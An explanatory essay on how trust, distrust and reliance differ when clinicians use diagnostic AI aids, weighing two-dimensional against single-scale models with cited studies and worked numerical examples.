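# Trust and distrust as separate constructs in clinicians' reliance on automated diagnostic aids

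## What trust, distrust and reliance mean when a clinician uses a diagnostic aid

A diagnostic aid is software that proposes, ranks or marks a possible diagnosis while a clinician makes the decision. Clinicians use such aids to read images, patient histories and test results, and psychologists, engineers and physicians study when clinicians follow the software. Much of this research concerns two attitudes, trust and distrust, and one behaviour, reliance. In everyday speech, people say that a doctor trusts the software if she follows it and distrusts it if she ignores it. Two chest X-rays from a Korean experiment show why researchers need to distinguish all three.

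At Seoul National University, 30 readers (20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents) judged 120 chest X-rays, first alone and later with software that marked possible lung cancers. RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes two of these readings. In one, a radiologist with 16 years of experience had read a 71-year-old man's X-ray as normal. After the software marked an area low in the right lung, the radiologist correctly marked a 6.8 cm cancer there. In the other, a radiologist with 17 years of experience had correctly marked a 3 cm cancer in a 65-year-old man's right upper lung, but withdrew the finding after the software classified the X-ray as normal.

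Both radiologists gave up a first opinion for the software's output. This is reliance, which means letting the output shape the decision, whatever one feels about it. The two radiologists used different versions of the software. The researchers had trained one version on their full data set and the other on a tenth of it, and they did not tell the readers that there were two. Readers changed their decisions more often with the better version, which the lead author, Chang Min Park, took as a sign of trust. He may be right, but his group counted changes of decision, and a good mark can change a radiologist's mind simply because it points to something she can then see for herself.

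### Kinds of aid, and who decides

The oldest aids follow fixed rules. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes decision-support software that checked prescriptions for dangerous combinations or raised an alert when a value crossed a threshold. Such alerts often fire when nothing is wrong, and clinicians override many of them.

Image markers, like the one in Seoul, learn from examples. A radiologist may see the marks from the start ("concurrent" reading) or only after her own search ("second reader"). Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled seven studies of software that marks nodules, small round spots that may be early cancers, on CT scans of the lung. Radiologists found more nodules with the software (a risk ratio of 1.39, with a 95% confidence interval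 from 1.08 to 1.79), though the studies varied widely and the true interval is probably wider. Four of the five studies that counted false positives reported more of them with the software, so radiologists have to sort the correct marks from the false ones. Clinicians have to do the same with the diagnoses proposed by the newest aids, language models that work from a written history.

Sorting good advice from bad is harder when the clinician cannot see where the advice comes from. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI* that she can trace a rule but often cannot trace the statistical patterns behind a learned model's output. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Charles Kahn, who edits a radiology journal on AI, describes the resulting uncertainty about whether a marked spot is really an abnormality and whether he is missing something the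 software has picked up.

The decision remains the clinician's, for ethical and legal reasons that Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) give in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. American law builds this idea into its definition of a medical device, which excludes certain decision-support software, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One condition for exclusion, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let the professional review the basis of a recommendation for herself, so that she need not rely primarily on it. Because this condition concerns the software's intended purpose, how much a clinician with a full worklist actually relies on it remains an empirical question.

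### Four things that go by the name of trust

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*. For Lee and See, trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. A radiologist who could immediately check every mark the aid made against a biopsy would face no uncertainty, and one who had nothing to lose from a mistake would not be vulnerable, so neither would need to trust the aid.

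Distrust here means an active expectation that the aid may mislead or cause harm, which is more than a lack of trust. A clinician may have little trust in a new aid because she knows nothing about it, yet not expect it to mislead her or cause harm.

Writers on the subject often confuse trust in an aid with the aid's trustworthiness, which is a property of the software and the task. How much trust an aid deserves can vary widely from one image to the next. In the Seoul experiment, the better version of the aid was right on every easy X-ray, 85% of those of intermediate difficulty and only 39% of the hard ones, though the hard group was small and the interval around the 39% runs from 17% to 64%.

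Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy the clinician believes the aid to be. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, distinguish it from the aid's actual trustworthiness. The two can differ widely, because reputation and a few memorable successes or failures also shape the belief. Wong and colleagues distinguish the judgment that a system is able and honest from the decision to trust it, which also depends on a person's general readiness to trust and her sense of the risk. A radiologist may accept a published accuracy figure and still not want to risk a patient's care on the aid. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, observe that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy model, and that people often trust an untrustworthy one.

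Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which in turn leads to an act. Other factors also affect whether an operator relies on a system. She may trust it but have no time to switch it on, or decide that using it is not worth the effort. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also matter.

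Fieldwork in a hospital supports this. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, observed radiologists in three departments who opened an AI tool's results after forming their own view. Radiologists in all three had similar attitudes towards adopting AI, but only the lung cancer radiologists regularly let the results change their diagnoses. The others mostly ignored the results. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the radiologists had a way to investigate a surprising result. The study describes attitudes towards AI adoption in general, not trust in a particular tool, so its evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

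The lung radiologists also show that one person's stance toward a tool can be mixed. One of them, Dr. V, asked how the tool could know that one spot was a nodule and another was not. When its results once failed to load, she messaged the technician, telephoned, put the scan aside to wait, and only reluctantly wrote her report without them. Her question does not necessarily express distrust, since a person can be puzzled by a tool without expecting it to mislead them. But someone who knew only about the call or only about the question would misjudge her stance.

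Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire, and reliance, which is a behaviour, by watching whether people change their answers. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that records only reliance has not measured trust.

### Trust that fits the aid

Lee and See judge whether trust is too high or too low by comparing it with what the automation can do. They call the correspondence between the two calibration, and draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead people to use the automation where they should not. Below it is what they call distrust, which may lead people to leave good automation unused. Distrust on this graph means too little trust for the automation's capability, so it has no separate scale.

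Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in the automation's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far a person's trust depends on the particular function or moment, rather than applying to the system as a whole. A radiologist who trusted the Seoul software equally on easy and hard images would lack both, even if her trust was about right on average.

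### The four outcomes of a consultation

An aid's advice is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the good ones. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, which was the second Seoul radiologist's mistake. Rejecting or ignoring right advice is under-reliance.

The medical literature often calls over-reliance "automation bias". *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, uses that term for the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, and "algorithmic aversion" for the opposite effect. A clinician who accepts one error from an aid has over-relied on it, but this does not establish a bias, because a tendency shows only over many cases. Visser and colleagues use "overtrust" for relying when one should not,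 which applies a word for an attitude to a behaviour.

The absence of a mark is also advice. Karraz and Shahin imagine a radiology department whose software finds 95% of lung nodules. When it returns "no findings" for a patient whose nodule is among the other 5%, the radiologist may search less carefully, and the record will show only that she missed something. They have not tested this hypothesis, but a count of accepted and rejected marks would leave out every such case.

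Calibrated reliance means accepting correct advice much more often than wrong advice, which is different from accepting less advice overall. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. A clinician works with it for a while, then hears about its failures and grows warier.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
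| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 15 points | 15 points |

The clinician has become more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Her acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice have both fallen by 20 percentage points, so the gap between them is unchanged. A hospital that counted only accepted errors would still see an improvement, because those fell from 16 to 12.

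The caution leads to more errors overall. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting wrong advice yields the right answer. At first she decides 80 cases correctly (76 plus 4), as many as the aid would have alone. Later she decides 68 correctly (60 plus 8). She has avoided four errors and made sixteen new ones, because the aid gave four times as much right advice as wrong. The trade might still be worth making if the four were missed cancers and the sixteen were unnecessary scans. That judgment depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and is not evidence that she has learned to spot the aid's errors.

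Visser and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Lower trust reduces over-reliance, but it also reduces appropriate reliance. The aim is to stop reliance if and only if it would be wrong, and to do that a clinician needs to be able to find reasons against a particular piece of advice.

A clinician's acceptance rate can match the aid's overall accuracy even if she doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If an aid gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a clinician who accepts 80% of them at random would, on average, accept 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would be zero.

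The gap is a simple but limited measure. With only 20 wrong answers in the set, a single decision moves the over-reliance rate by five points, so a small change in the gap may be chance. Other measures can also disagree with it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for separating caution from the ability to discriminate, converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve. The distance between the two positions is an index called d′. For this clinician, d′ falls from about 0.80 to 0.42, so by that index she has become worse at telling right advice from wrong, and the gap does not show any improvement either.

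It is also hard to define acceptance. If a dermatologist has already decided that a mole is benign and the aid's output is "benign", her agreement is little evidence of reliance. Küper and colleagues, who studied 223 dermatologists, therefore looked at cases where the first opinion and the advice differed. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person with a wrong first answer switches to right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a person with a right first answer keeps it despite wrong advice. The dermatologists scored 10% on the first and 86% on the second. Because they mostly kept their first answers whether those were right or wrong, the 86% is weak evidence of good judgment.

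Trust and distrust are the attitudes behind what clinicians do with advice, and there are two views of how they relate. In the one-dimensional view, they are opposite ends of a single scale, so a clinician who trusts an aid more must distrust it less. In the two-dimensional view, they are separate scales, each running from low to high, so a clinician can have both high trust and high distrust of the same aid.

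## The case for trust and distrust as two separate dimensions

The two-dimensional view developed in sociology and the study of organisations, where researchers were thinking about trust in colleagues, business partners and governments rather than software. It starts from an argument about what trust does for people. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann wrote in *Trust and Power* that a person without any trust could not even get up in the morning. Too many things might go wrong for anyone to weigh them all before acting, so people need some way to narrow the possibilities.

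Luhmann called trust and distrust "functional equivalents" because both make a complicated situation simple enough to act in. They do this through different mechanisms, which Scharowski and Perrig (2023) describe in *Distrust in (X)AI*. Trust takes bad outcomes out of consideration, which lets a person act and accept the risk. Distrust emphasises the bad outcomes and prompts her to protect herself. For example, a passenger who trusts a taxi driver stops thinking about crooked routes and gets in. A passenger who distrusts him focuses on that possibility, so she follows the journey on her phone or takes the train instead.

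If Luhmann is right, distrust is more than the absence of trust, because a passenger who neither trusted nor distrusted the driver would still have every possibility to consider. But his argument doesn't show that one person can score high on both at the same time. It treats trust and distrust as functional equivalents, so one can replace the other, and a passenger who distrusts the driver and takes the train instead no longer needs to trust the driver. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) summarise a classification by Basel and Brühl that puts Luhmann among the theorists for whom trust and distrust exclude each other, although later advocates of two dimensions build on his work.

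### How one relationship can hold both

The claim that trust and distrust can coexist comes from Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, an article in a management journal. They define distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". The word "confident" separates distrust from low trust. A person with low trust lacks hope and faith in the other party, whereas a person with high distrust expects harm and becomes wary and watchful. Trust concerns whether the other party will do good and distrust concerns whether it will do harm, so a person who expects no good does not necessarily expect harm.

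People deal with each other over many matters, and may be reliable in some but not in others. Suppose a shopkeeper buys from a wholesaler who always delivers excellent goods but often overcharges her. She has good grounds to expect both benefit and harm. Lewicki and colleagues treat this tension as a normal part of relationships, whereas earlier theories assumed that people seek balance and that she would eventually settle on one consistent attitude to the wholesaler. *Trust and distrust definitions* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001) gives the example of Roosevelt and Stalin, who both trusted and distrusted each other while cooperating in the Second World War.

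Crossing the two scales produces four combinations. The shopkeeper might have a different supplier in each.

| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Hope and confidence, with little felt need for protection. She orders from an old supplier and never looks at the bill. | Hope of benefit together with wariness. She orders the excellent goods and checks every invoice. |
| Low trust | Neither hope nor fear. She has hardly dealt with this supplier and has no particular expectations. | Fear and suspicion with no hope of benefit. She stays away, or refuses to pay before delivery. |

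Treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions allows a person to be high in both. Lewicki and colleagues describe such people as pursuing opportunities while continually monitoring the risks, which other writers sum up as "trust but verify". On a single scale, a shopkeeper who trusts her supplier in many ways but strongly suspects him of overcharging would have to mark the middle, as would one who hardly knows her supplier. Scharowski and Perrig illustrate the problem with Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it but would score as roughly neutral on a scale with two opposite ends. The distinction matters in practice because an unfamiliar supplier calls for a trial order, while one who overcharges calls for an audit.

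Advocates disagree about how independent the two scales are. Some call them orthogonal, meaning that a person's position on one does not predict her position on the other. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the 1998 framework as making a weaker claim, that high trust usually goes with low distrust but medium levels of both occur together in some situations. The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because it already predicts a negative correlation between trust and distrust, whereas a strong one would refute the orthogonal version. Its advocates have not said how strong the correlation would have to be to make the second scale redundant. Peters also describes a third possibility, taken from Basel and Brühl, that trust and distrust form one continuum with a distinct middle state, suspicion, in which people look for more information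 before they commit themselves.

### Different causes and different effects

A second scale would add little if everything that raised trust lowered distrust by the same amount. So advocates also claim that the two attitudes have different causes and effects. If they do, a manager who removes every reason for her staff to distrust her may still not gain their trust.

Proponents of two separate dimensions claim that trust and distrust arise from different expectations and different emotions. In their view, the prospect of benefit produces trust, and the prospect of harm produces distrust. Luhmann thought that trust was calm and that distrust was emotionally charged, a part of the instinct for survival. Lewicki and colleagues associated trust with hope, faith and confidence, and distrust with fear, scepticism and cynicism. McKnight and Chervany (2001) drew a similar contrast in the title of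 their paper, *While Trust Is Cool and Collected, Distrust Is Fiery and Frenzied*.

The emotional contrast is plausible, but it can easily lead researchers to confuse these emotions with trust and distrust. Luhmann, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, complained that empirical research on trust and distrust in politics had confused trust with other things, including "hopes and worries". A study might well find that hope and fear vary separately, but researchers would need a further argument to show that trust and distrust do too, because a person can fear an operation and still trust the surgeon completely.

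Trust and distrust are also said to change at different speeds. Trust is supposed to be easy to lose and hard to gain, and the reverse is said of distrust. Peters found this pattern when he asked people to sort images with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right 90% of the time at first, then gradually fell to 45%, and later returned to 90%. Participants' trust fell and their distrust rose after the advice got worse, and neither returned to its starting level. Peters says he can't tell from his data whether there are one or two dimensions, because he measured each attitude with a single question. The results would also fit a single scale on which people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

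Trust should lead people to take a risk, and distrust should lead them to monitor and protect themselves. Several psychology experiments find that distrust also changes how people think. Paaßen and colleagues cite work by Schul and others in which distrust made people think of ideas that conflicted with a message. Distrustful people also did better than trusting people when the situation was unusual and routine strategies failed. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describe experiments by Posten and Gino in which distrustful participants remembered more than trusting participants or a control group. Posten and Gino attribute this to trust drawing attention to similarities, which blur together in memory, and distrust drawing attention to differences. In one of their experiments, trusting participants also accepted more misinformation.

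These experiments are good evidence that distrust is more than the absence of trust, but weaker evidence that it is a separate dimension. Groups made distrustful, left neutral or made trusting could behave differently even if trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. To show that the two are separate, an experimenter would have to raise distrust without changing trust, and then show that behaviour changed.

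### Evidence from online sellers and office software

Dimoka (2010), in *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust*, used a brain scanner to try to separate the two attitudes. She scanned 15 people while they judged four online sellers, whose profiles she had designed to produce the four combinations of high and low trust and distrust. Participants saw a seller's profile for three seconds, then saw a statement about the seller and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Some statements expressed trust, such as that the seller would keep the buyer's interests in mind, and others expressed distrust, such as that the seller would behave fraudulently.

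Trust was associated with activity in areas that included the caudate nucleus and the orbitofrontal cortex, and distrust with activity in the amygdala and the insular cortex. Scharowski and Perrig describe the first group as areas involved in reward, prediction and uncertainty, and the second as areas involved in intense emotion and the fear of loss. This fits well with the contrast between cool trust and fiery distrust.

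Dimoka's findings warrant caution because the sample was only fifteen people and the statistical threshold was lenient (p < 0.05, uncorrected for the number of comparisons), although she did limit the analysis to chosen regions. The distrust statements mentioned harm and fraud, so the amygdala may have responded to alarming words as much as to an attitude towards the seller. Even if trust and distrust involve separate brain areas, they could still lie on a single scale, just as temperature is one dimension although human skin has different receptors for warmth and cold.

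The written answers from 177 people give mixed support for treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions. Dimoka ran a factor analysis, a method of finding which answers go together. In the two-factor version, the trust statements clustered on one factor and the distrust statements on the other. Each statement's loading, from −1 to 1, measures how closely it goes with a factor. The distrust statements had loadings of 0.78 to 0.87 on their own factor, but also −0.62 to −0.75 on the trust factor, so people who agreed with them tended strongly to reject the trust statements. This fits the modest version of the two-dimensional view but counts against the orthogonal one. The wording is also a problem. One distrust statement is that it is uncertain whether the seller would keep its promises, but an uncertain person does not confidently expect harm, so the statement describes low trust under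 the 1998 definition.

Peters and Visser review several studies of websites and workplace software that looked for separate causes and effects of trust and distrust. On sites that offered expert advice, McKnight and colleagues found that people's general disposition to distrust predicted how risky they thought the site was better than their disposition to trust did. Thielsch and colleagues, who studied information systems at work, found that trust and distrust influenced different outcomes. Both findings are evidence for two constructs, because if distrust were only low trust, the two scales should predict the same things with opposite signs. Benamati and colleagues also found two distinct constructs among users of online banking, but they traced both to the same causes and used a single outcome, the intention to use the service. That design could not reveal the different causes and effects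 that the theory predicts. They suggested that how closely people monitor the system would be a better outcome for distrust.

Theorists began to agree that trust and distrust were separate before there was much evidence for it. McKnight and Chervany wrote in 2001 that most trust theorists now regarded the two as separate constructs that were opposites of each other. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis replied that opposites hardly need separate constructs. In 2006 Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, still presented the one- and two-dimensional models as different approaches. Vaske, whose work on distrust in organisations Peters and Visser cite, complained that writing on the two-dimensional approach mostly repeated common-sense assumptions and offered little evidence. Even Lewicki, nearly twenty years after the original article, concluded with his co-authors that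 research on distrust in organisations lacked coherence (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017).

### Why AI researchers took it up

The view came to AI largely through work on explainable AI (often "XAI"), which tries to show users why a model produced its output. When a good explanation exposes a bad decision, for instance by revealing that the model relied on a false causal link, users should trust the output less, although many people in the field assumed that explanations would increase trust. Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing trust in artificial intelligence*, therefore wanted explanations to increase both users' trust in AI that deserves it ("warranted trust") and their distrust of AI that does not ("warranted distrust"), as Scharowski and Perrig report.

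Although Scharowski and Perrig question whether a one-dimensional model can account for an increase in both trust and distrust, it can if the trustworthy AI and the untrustworthy AI are different systems. The user moves up the scale for one and down it for the other. The field had neglected distrust, and the fact that it can be warranted gives designers a reason to value it, but does not require them to measure it separately from trust.

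Peters and Visser argue more directly for separating trust and distrust. Like Visser and colleagues, they hold that lowering trust alone reduces good reliance along with bad, and that users must be able to find reasons against wrong advice. The standard one-dimensional definition, by Mayer and colleagues, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Trust defined this way doesn't give users the ability to find such reasons, and Peters and Visser propose that "a healthy amount" of distrust, alongside trust, would.

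A researcher who measures only trust cannot tell whether a new feature helps users notice wrong outputs. If it does, scores on a trust questionnaire might fall because users now see more errors, stay the same, or even rise because users who can check the system are more willing to use it. A separate measure of distrust might pick up the extra wariness and monitoring.

The argument is weakest where it moves from an ability to an attitude. A wary radiologist may look harder at a marked spot, but finding a reason to reject it depends on what the image shows and how much she knows. Distrust can also lead people to reject good advice. Paaßen and colleagues report that the psychologist Ruth Mayo describes a distrustful mindset as a "double-edged sword" that makes people more sensitive to false information but also more inclined to disbelieve what is true. Peters and Visser's argument requires distrust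 that rises for wrong outputs and stays low for right ones. A high score on a distrust scale would not guarantee this, so much of their argument depends on the distrust being "healthy".

Paaßen and colleagues use "healthy distrust" more broadly. They describe it as a careful or negative stance, partly rational and partly emotional, toward a particular use of AI in a particular social setting when something about that use seems wrong. In their example, a health insurer raises premiums or refuses cover based on a system's estimates of a person's risk of many illnesses. Even if independent agencies have certified the system and its estimates are accurate, a customer can have good reason for distrust, because the insurer makes money by overestimating her risk, and improving the software would not change that.

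The example draws on another of Luhmann's distinctions, between risk and danger, which Paaßen and colleagues explain. Risk comes from one's own decisions, and danger comes from outside. The person who decides to use an AI system takes a risk, while the people its output affects face a danger they did not choose. Luhmann connected trust only with risk, so on his account it makes little sense to ask the insurer's customers to trust the system, since they have no decision to make about it. A clinician who can accept or reject an aid's advice takes a risk in this sense, while her patient, like the insurer's customers, mostly faces a danger.

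Paaßen and colleagues also point out that the 1998 definition is difficult to apply to software, because Lewicki and colleagues included in distrust a tendency to attribute sinister intentions to the other party, and software has none. Peters, too, warns that ideas about trust between people may not all apply to machines. For an AI system, the expectation of harm has to be based on something else, such as the system's errors or the motives of the organisation that uses it.

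According to Paaßen and colleagues, a user needs some experience with a diagnosis, and has to trust that experience, to distrust an AI's version of it in a healthy way. A computer scientist who knew no medicine might instead distrust a result because of artefacts in the image. Someone with neither kind of knowledge has little basis for distrust. Even a person with sound reasons for distrust may be unable to act on them if workplace rules require her to follow the output.

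### One system, two tasks

In most examples of coexistence, the trust and the distrust concern different tasks. Scharowski and Perrig observe that a person might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to write code or play chess. They suggest that a two-dimensional model is better suited to such a system because it does so many things. But a single scale can also capture this difference if users rate each task separately. A user might rate the system 6 out of 7 for emails and 2 for chess. Lee and See's notion of specificity already allows trust to vary in this way.

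The same reply applies to the shopkeeper example, in which he trusts the wholesaler's goods and distrusts his invoices. It probably applies to Roosevelt and Stalin, who could rely on each other to fight Germany and on little else. It also applies to a clinician who trusts an aid's output but distrusts her hospital's plans for it, because the output and the plans are different things. In each case, one person has a mixed attitude to the whole but may have an unmixed attitude to every part. Under the many-facets argument, a single overall score can mislead, but the remedy may be to ask more specific questions rather than add a new dimension.

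To find both trust and distrust of the same thing, researchers have to keep the task fixed. Holding both attitudes toward a single piece of advice seems nearly impossible, at least when they depend on how likely the advice is to be right. If a radiologist thinks a mark on a scan has a 70% chance of being a real nodule, it follows that she thinks it has a 30% chance of being a false alarm.

Over many cases, a clinician can expect both more benefit and more harm from one aid than from another, because an aid can also make no difference. Suppose she is comparing two aids that do the same task. Over 100 scans, she expects the first to correct her in 20 cases where she would have been wrong and to mislead her in 10 where she would have been right. She expects the second to correct her in two cases and mislead her in one. She therefore expects more benefit and more harm from the first aid, which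 could not happen if one expectation were the reverse of the other. The two questions from 1998 have separate answers here, even though both concern the same task.

This case supports the two-dimensional view, and the reply about separate tasks does not apply to it. But the case does not show whether the radiologist keeps hope and wariness separate. She may hold both, using the first diagnostic aid eagerly and checking everything it marks. Or she may weigh them against each other and arrive at one overall willingness to depend on the aid, which is what a defender of the single scale means by trust.

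## The case for a single scale, and for studying reliance alone

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and they defend treating it as one overall willingness. In 2007 they responded to McKnight and Chervany's claim that trust and distrust were both separate constructs and opposites. They wrote that if the two are opposites, there is "little added value" in separating them, in a passage quoted by Scharowski and Perrig. A willingness also has a lowest point, at which a person will take no risk with the other party, so a second scale would have nothing lower to measure.

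Two things can be opposites in different senses. Tall and short are two ends of a single scale, height. Income and spending are also opposites, but they are separate amounts, and knowing that a household saved £100 last month does not reveal what it earned or spent. A single-scale theorist can accept that a clinician's expectations of benefit and harm are like income and spending, and still hold that her trust is like the balance. The aid that corrects a radiologist in 20 scans out of 100 and misleads her in 10 brings a net gain of ten correct readings, while the weaker aid brings a net gain of one, and she can use this balance to choose between them.

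Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also saw no viable evidence that distrust was conceptually different from trust, according to Scharowski and Perrig, and argued that researchers who studied distrust had merely reversed their trust items. If researchers ask whether a system is reliable and then whether it is unreliable, the second answer can hardly reveal a new attitude. This criticism would apply to Dimoka's later statement about uncertain promises but not to the one about fraud, since a buyer can doubt that a seller will look after her interests without expecting fraud.

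### One scale for both kinds of error

The argument from parsimony is that researchers should not add a second attitude if one already explains clinicians' mistakes. Engineers have long used only one. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea to the 1980s, when researchers found that people followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong. They also describe accidents, including one involving a train at Baltimore, that operators helped cause by trusting their control systems too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) discussed both failures in one article, calling them the misuse and disuse of automation.

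The same scale covers diagnosis, where too much trust leads to over-reliance and too little leads to under-reliance. It can even describe a clinician who makes both errors, such as a radiologist who trusts the Seoul software too little on easy X-rays and too much on hard ones. To find this out, researchers would have to ask her about easy and hard X-rays separately, but they would not have to ask about distrust.

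A second scale also has to provide information that researchers could not get from the first. Suppose that trust and distrust scores correlate at −0.80, and that each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85, which means that 85% of the variation in its scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. The standard correction for noise, here dividing by 0.85, gives a correlation of −0.94 between the attitudes themselves. Squaring that correlation shows that trust would account for about 89% of the variation in distrust. The other 11% might still matter if it predicted which radiologists miss a cancer, but anyone proposing the second scale would have to show that it does.

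The main objection to a single scale is that it gives the same middling score to a clinician who is indifferent to the aid and one who is torn about it. The first may need a demonstration, whereas the second has already seen plenty of the aid and needs help deciding which of its marks to check.

The problem also arises away from the middle of the scale. Suppose a third aid corrects the radiologist in 10 scans out of 100 and never misleads her. Its net gain is the same as that of the aid that corrects her in 20 and misleads her in 10. If her willingness to depend on an aid follows the net gain, she will give both the same score. But checking the third aid's corrections would waste her time, while checking the other's could prevent up to ten mistakes.

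A defender of the single scale can partly fix this by also asking the clinician how much experience she has with the aid, or by letting her answer "no opinion". Either would separate the indifferent clinician from the torn one, but not the two aids from each other. To separate the aids, researchers would have to ask how often she expects each to mislead her, which is close to asking about distrust. Two scales may not identify the indifferent clinician either. Scharowski and Perrig cite work by Kam and colleagues in which people without strong opinions chose answers near the midpoint and tended to agree with both positive and negative statements. An indifferent clinician who did this would score in the middle on both scales, when she should score low on both, and would look mildly torn.

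### Leaving attitudes out

Other researchers think this dispute hardly matters for patients. In their 2006 review, Lewicki and colleagues distinguish between a behavioural tradition, in which researchers infer trust from people's choices, and a psychological one, which includes both the one- and two-dimensional models. They concede that the two traditions may be impossible to tell apart by observable behaviour.

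The argument for studying only reliance on diagnostic aids is that patients are harmed when clinicians accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, and researchers can observe both. If a radiologist accepts an aid's incorrect "no findings" result, a patient with cancer goes home untreated, whatever the radiologist felt about the aid.

Researchers can study reliance without asking anyone about trust. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have started with similar attitudes, so the flawed advice is the likely cause of the difference.

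Such trials work because the researchers know the right answers. In a clinic, a biopsy result may arrive months later, and a radiologist who sees the aid's marks from the start leaves no record of what she would have thought without them. Reliance is therefore easier to observe than an attitude only when someone has set up the comparison.

Changing people's attitudes may also do little to change their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users to judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A hospital that had measured only its clinicians' confidence would have judged that information effective. In other studies, attitude and behaviour move together. A 2008 study of a military aid for identifying targets found that people who knew how reliable the aid was both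 trusted it more and relied on it more than people who did not.

### When a clinician should follow the aid

*Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?*, a framework published in 2026, derives how a clinician should respond to an aid from the relative accuracy of clinician and AI and from how far their errors complement each other, rather than from the clinician's attitude. Errors complement each other when the two go wrong on different cases, so that each could correct the other. Because a response is something the clinician does, the "trust" in the title amounts to reliance.

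A simple calculation shows why both facts matter. In each row of this table, a clinician and an aid separately judged the same 100 yes-or-no cases.

| | Clinician right | Aid right | Only aid right | Only clinician right | Both wrong | Best possible together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger aid, shared errors | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Weaker aid, shared errors | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
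| Equal accuracy, separate errors | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The clinician should accept the stronger aid's answer whenever they disagree, because she can only lose right answers by overruling it. She should always keep her own answer when using the weaker aid. The pair can do better than either alone only in the third row, and only if she can tell in which of the 40 disagreements she is right.

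Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. Suppose that, of 100 cases, the clinician is right in 80 and the aid in 90, and that their errors are independent. Both are then right in 72 cases, only the aid in 18, only the clinician in 8 and neither in 2. If she accepts the aid's right answer in a share *h* of the 18 cases and keeps her own right answer in a share *k* of the 8, her final score is 72 + 18*h* + 8*k*.

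Her score can be calculated without any measure of trust or distrust. She could score 90 by always accepting the aid's answer. To do better, she needs 8*k* to be greater than 18(1 − *h*), which means that when they disagree, she must reject more wrong answers than right ones. If she rejects a fifth of the aid's right answers in these disagreements, she has to reject more than 45% of its wrong ones. With the rates of Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, 10% for *h* and 86% for *k*, she would score about 81, just above the 80 she scores alone.

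The choice of comparison also matters. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, proposes testing whether clinician and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. The clinician who scores 81 passes that test, although her patients would have done better with the aid's answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in many studies where AI advice improved people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people, so they could have improved simply by always following it. Ethical and legal considerations aside, it is hard to say why a human should take part in such cases.

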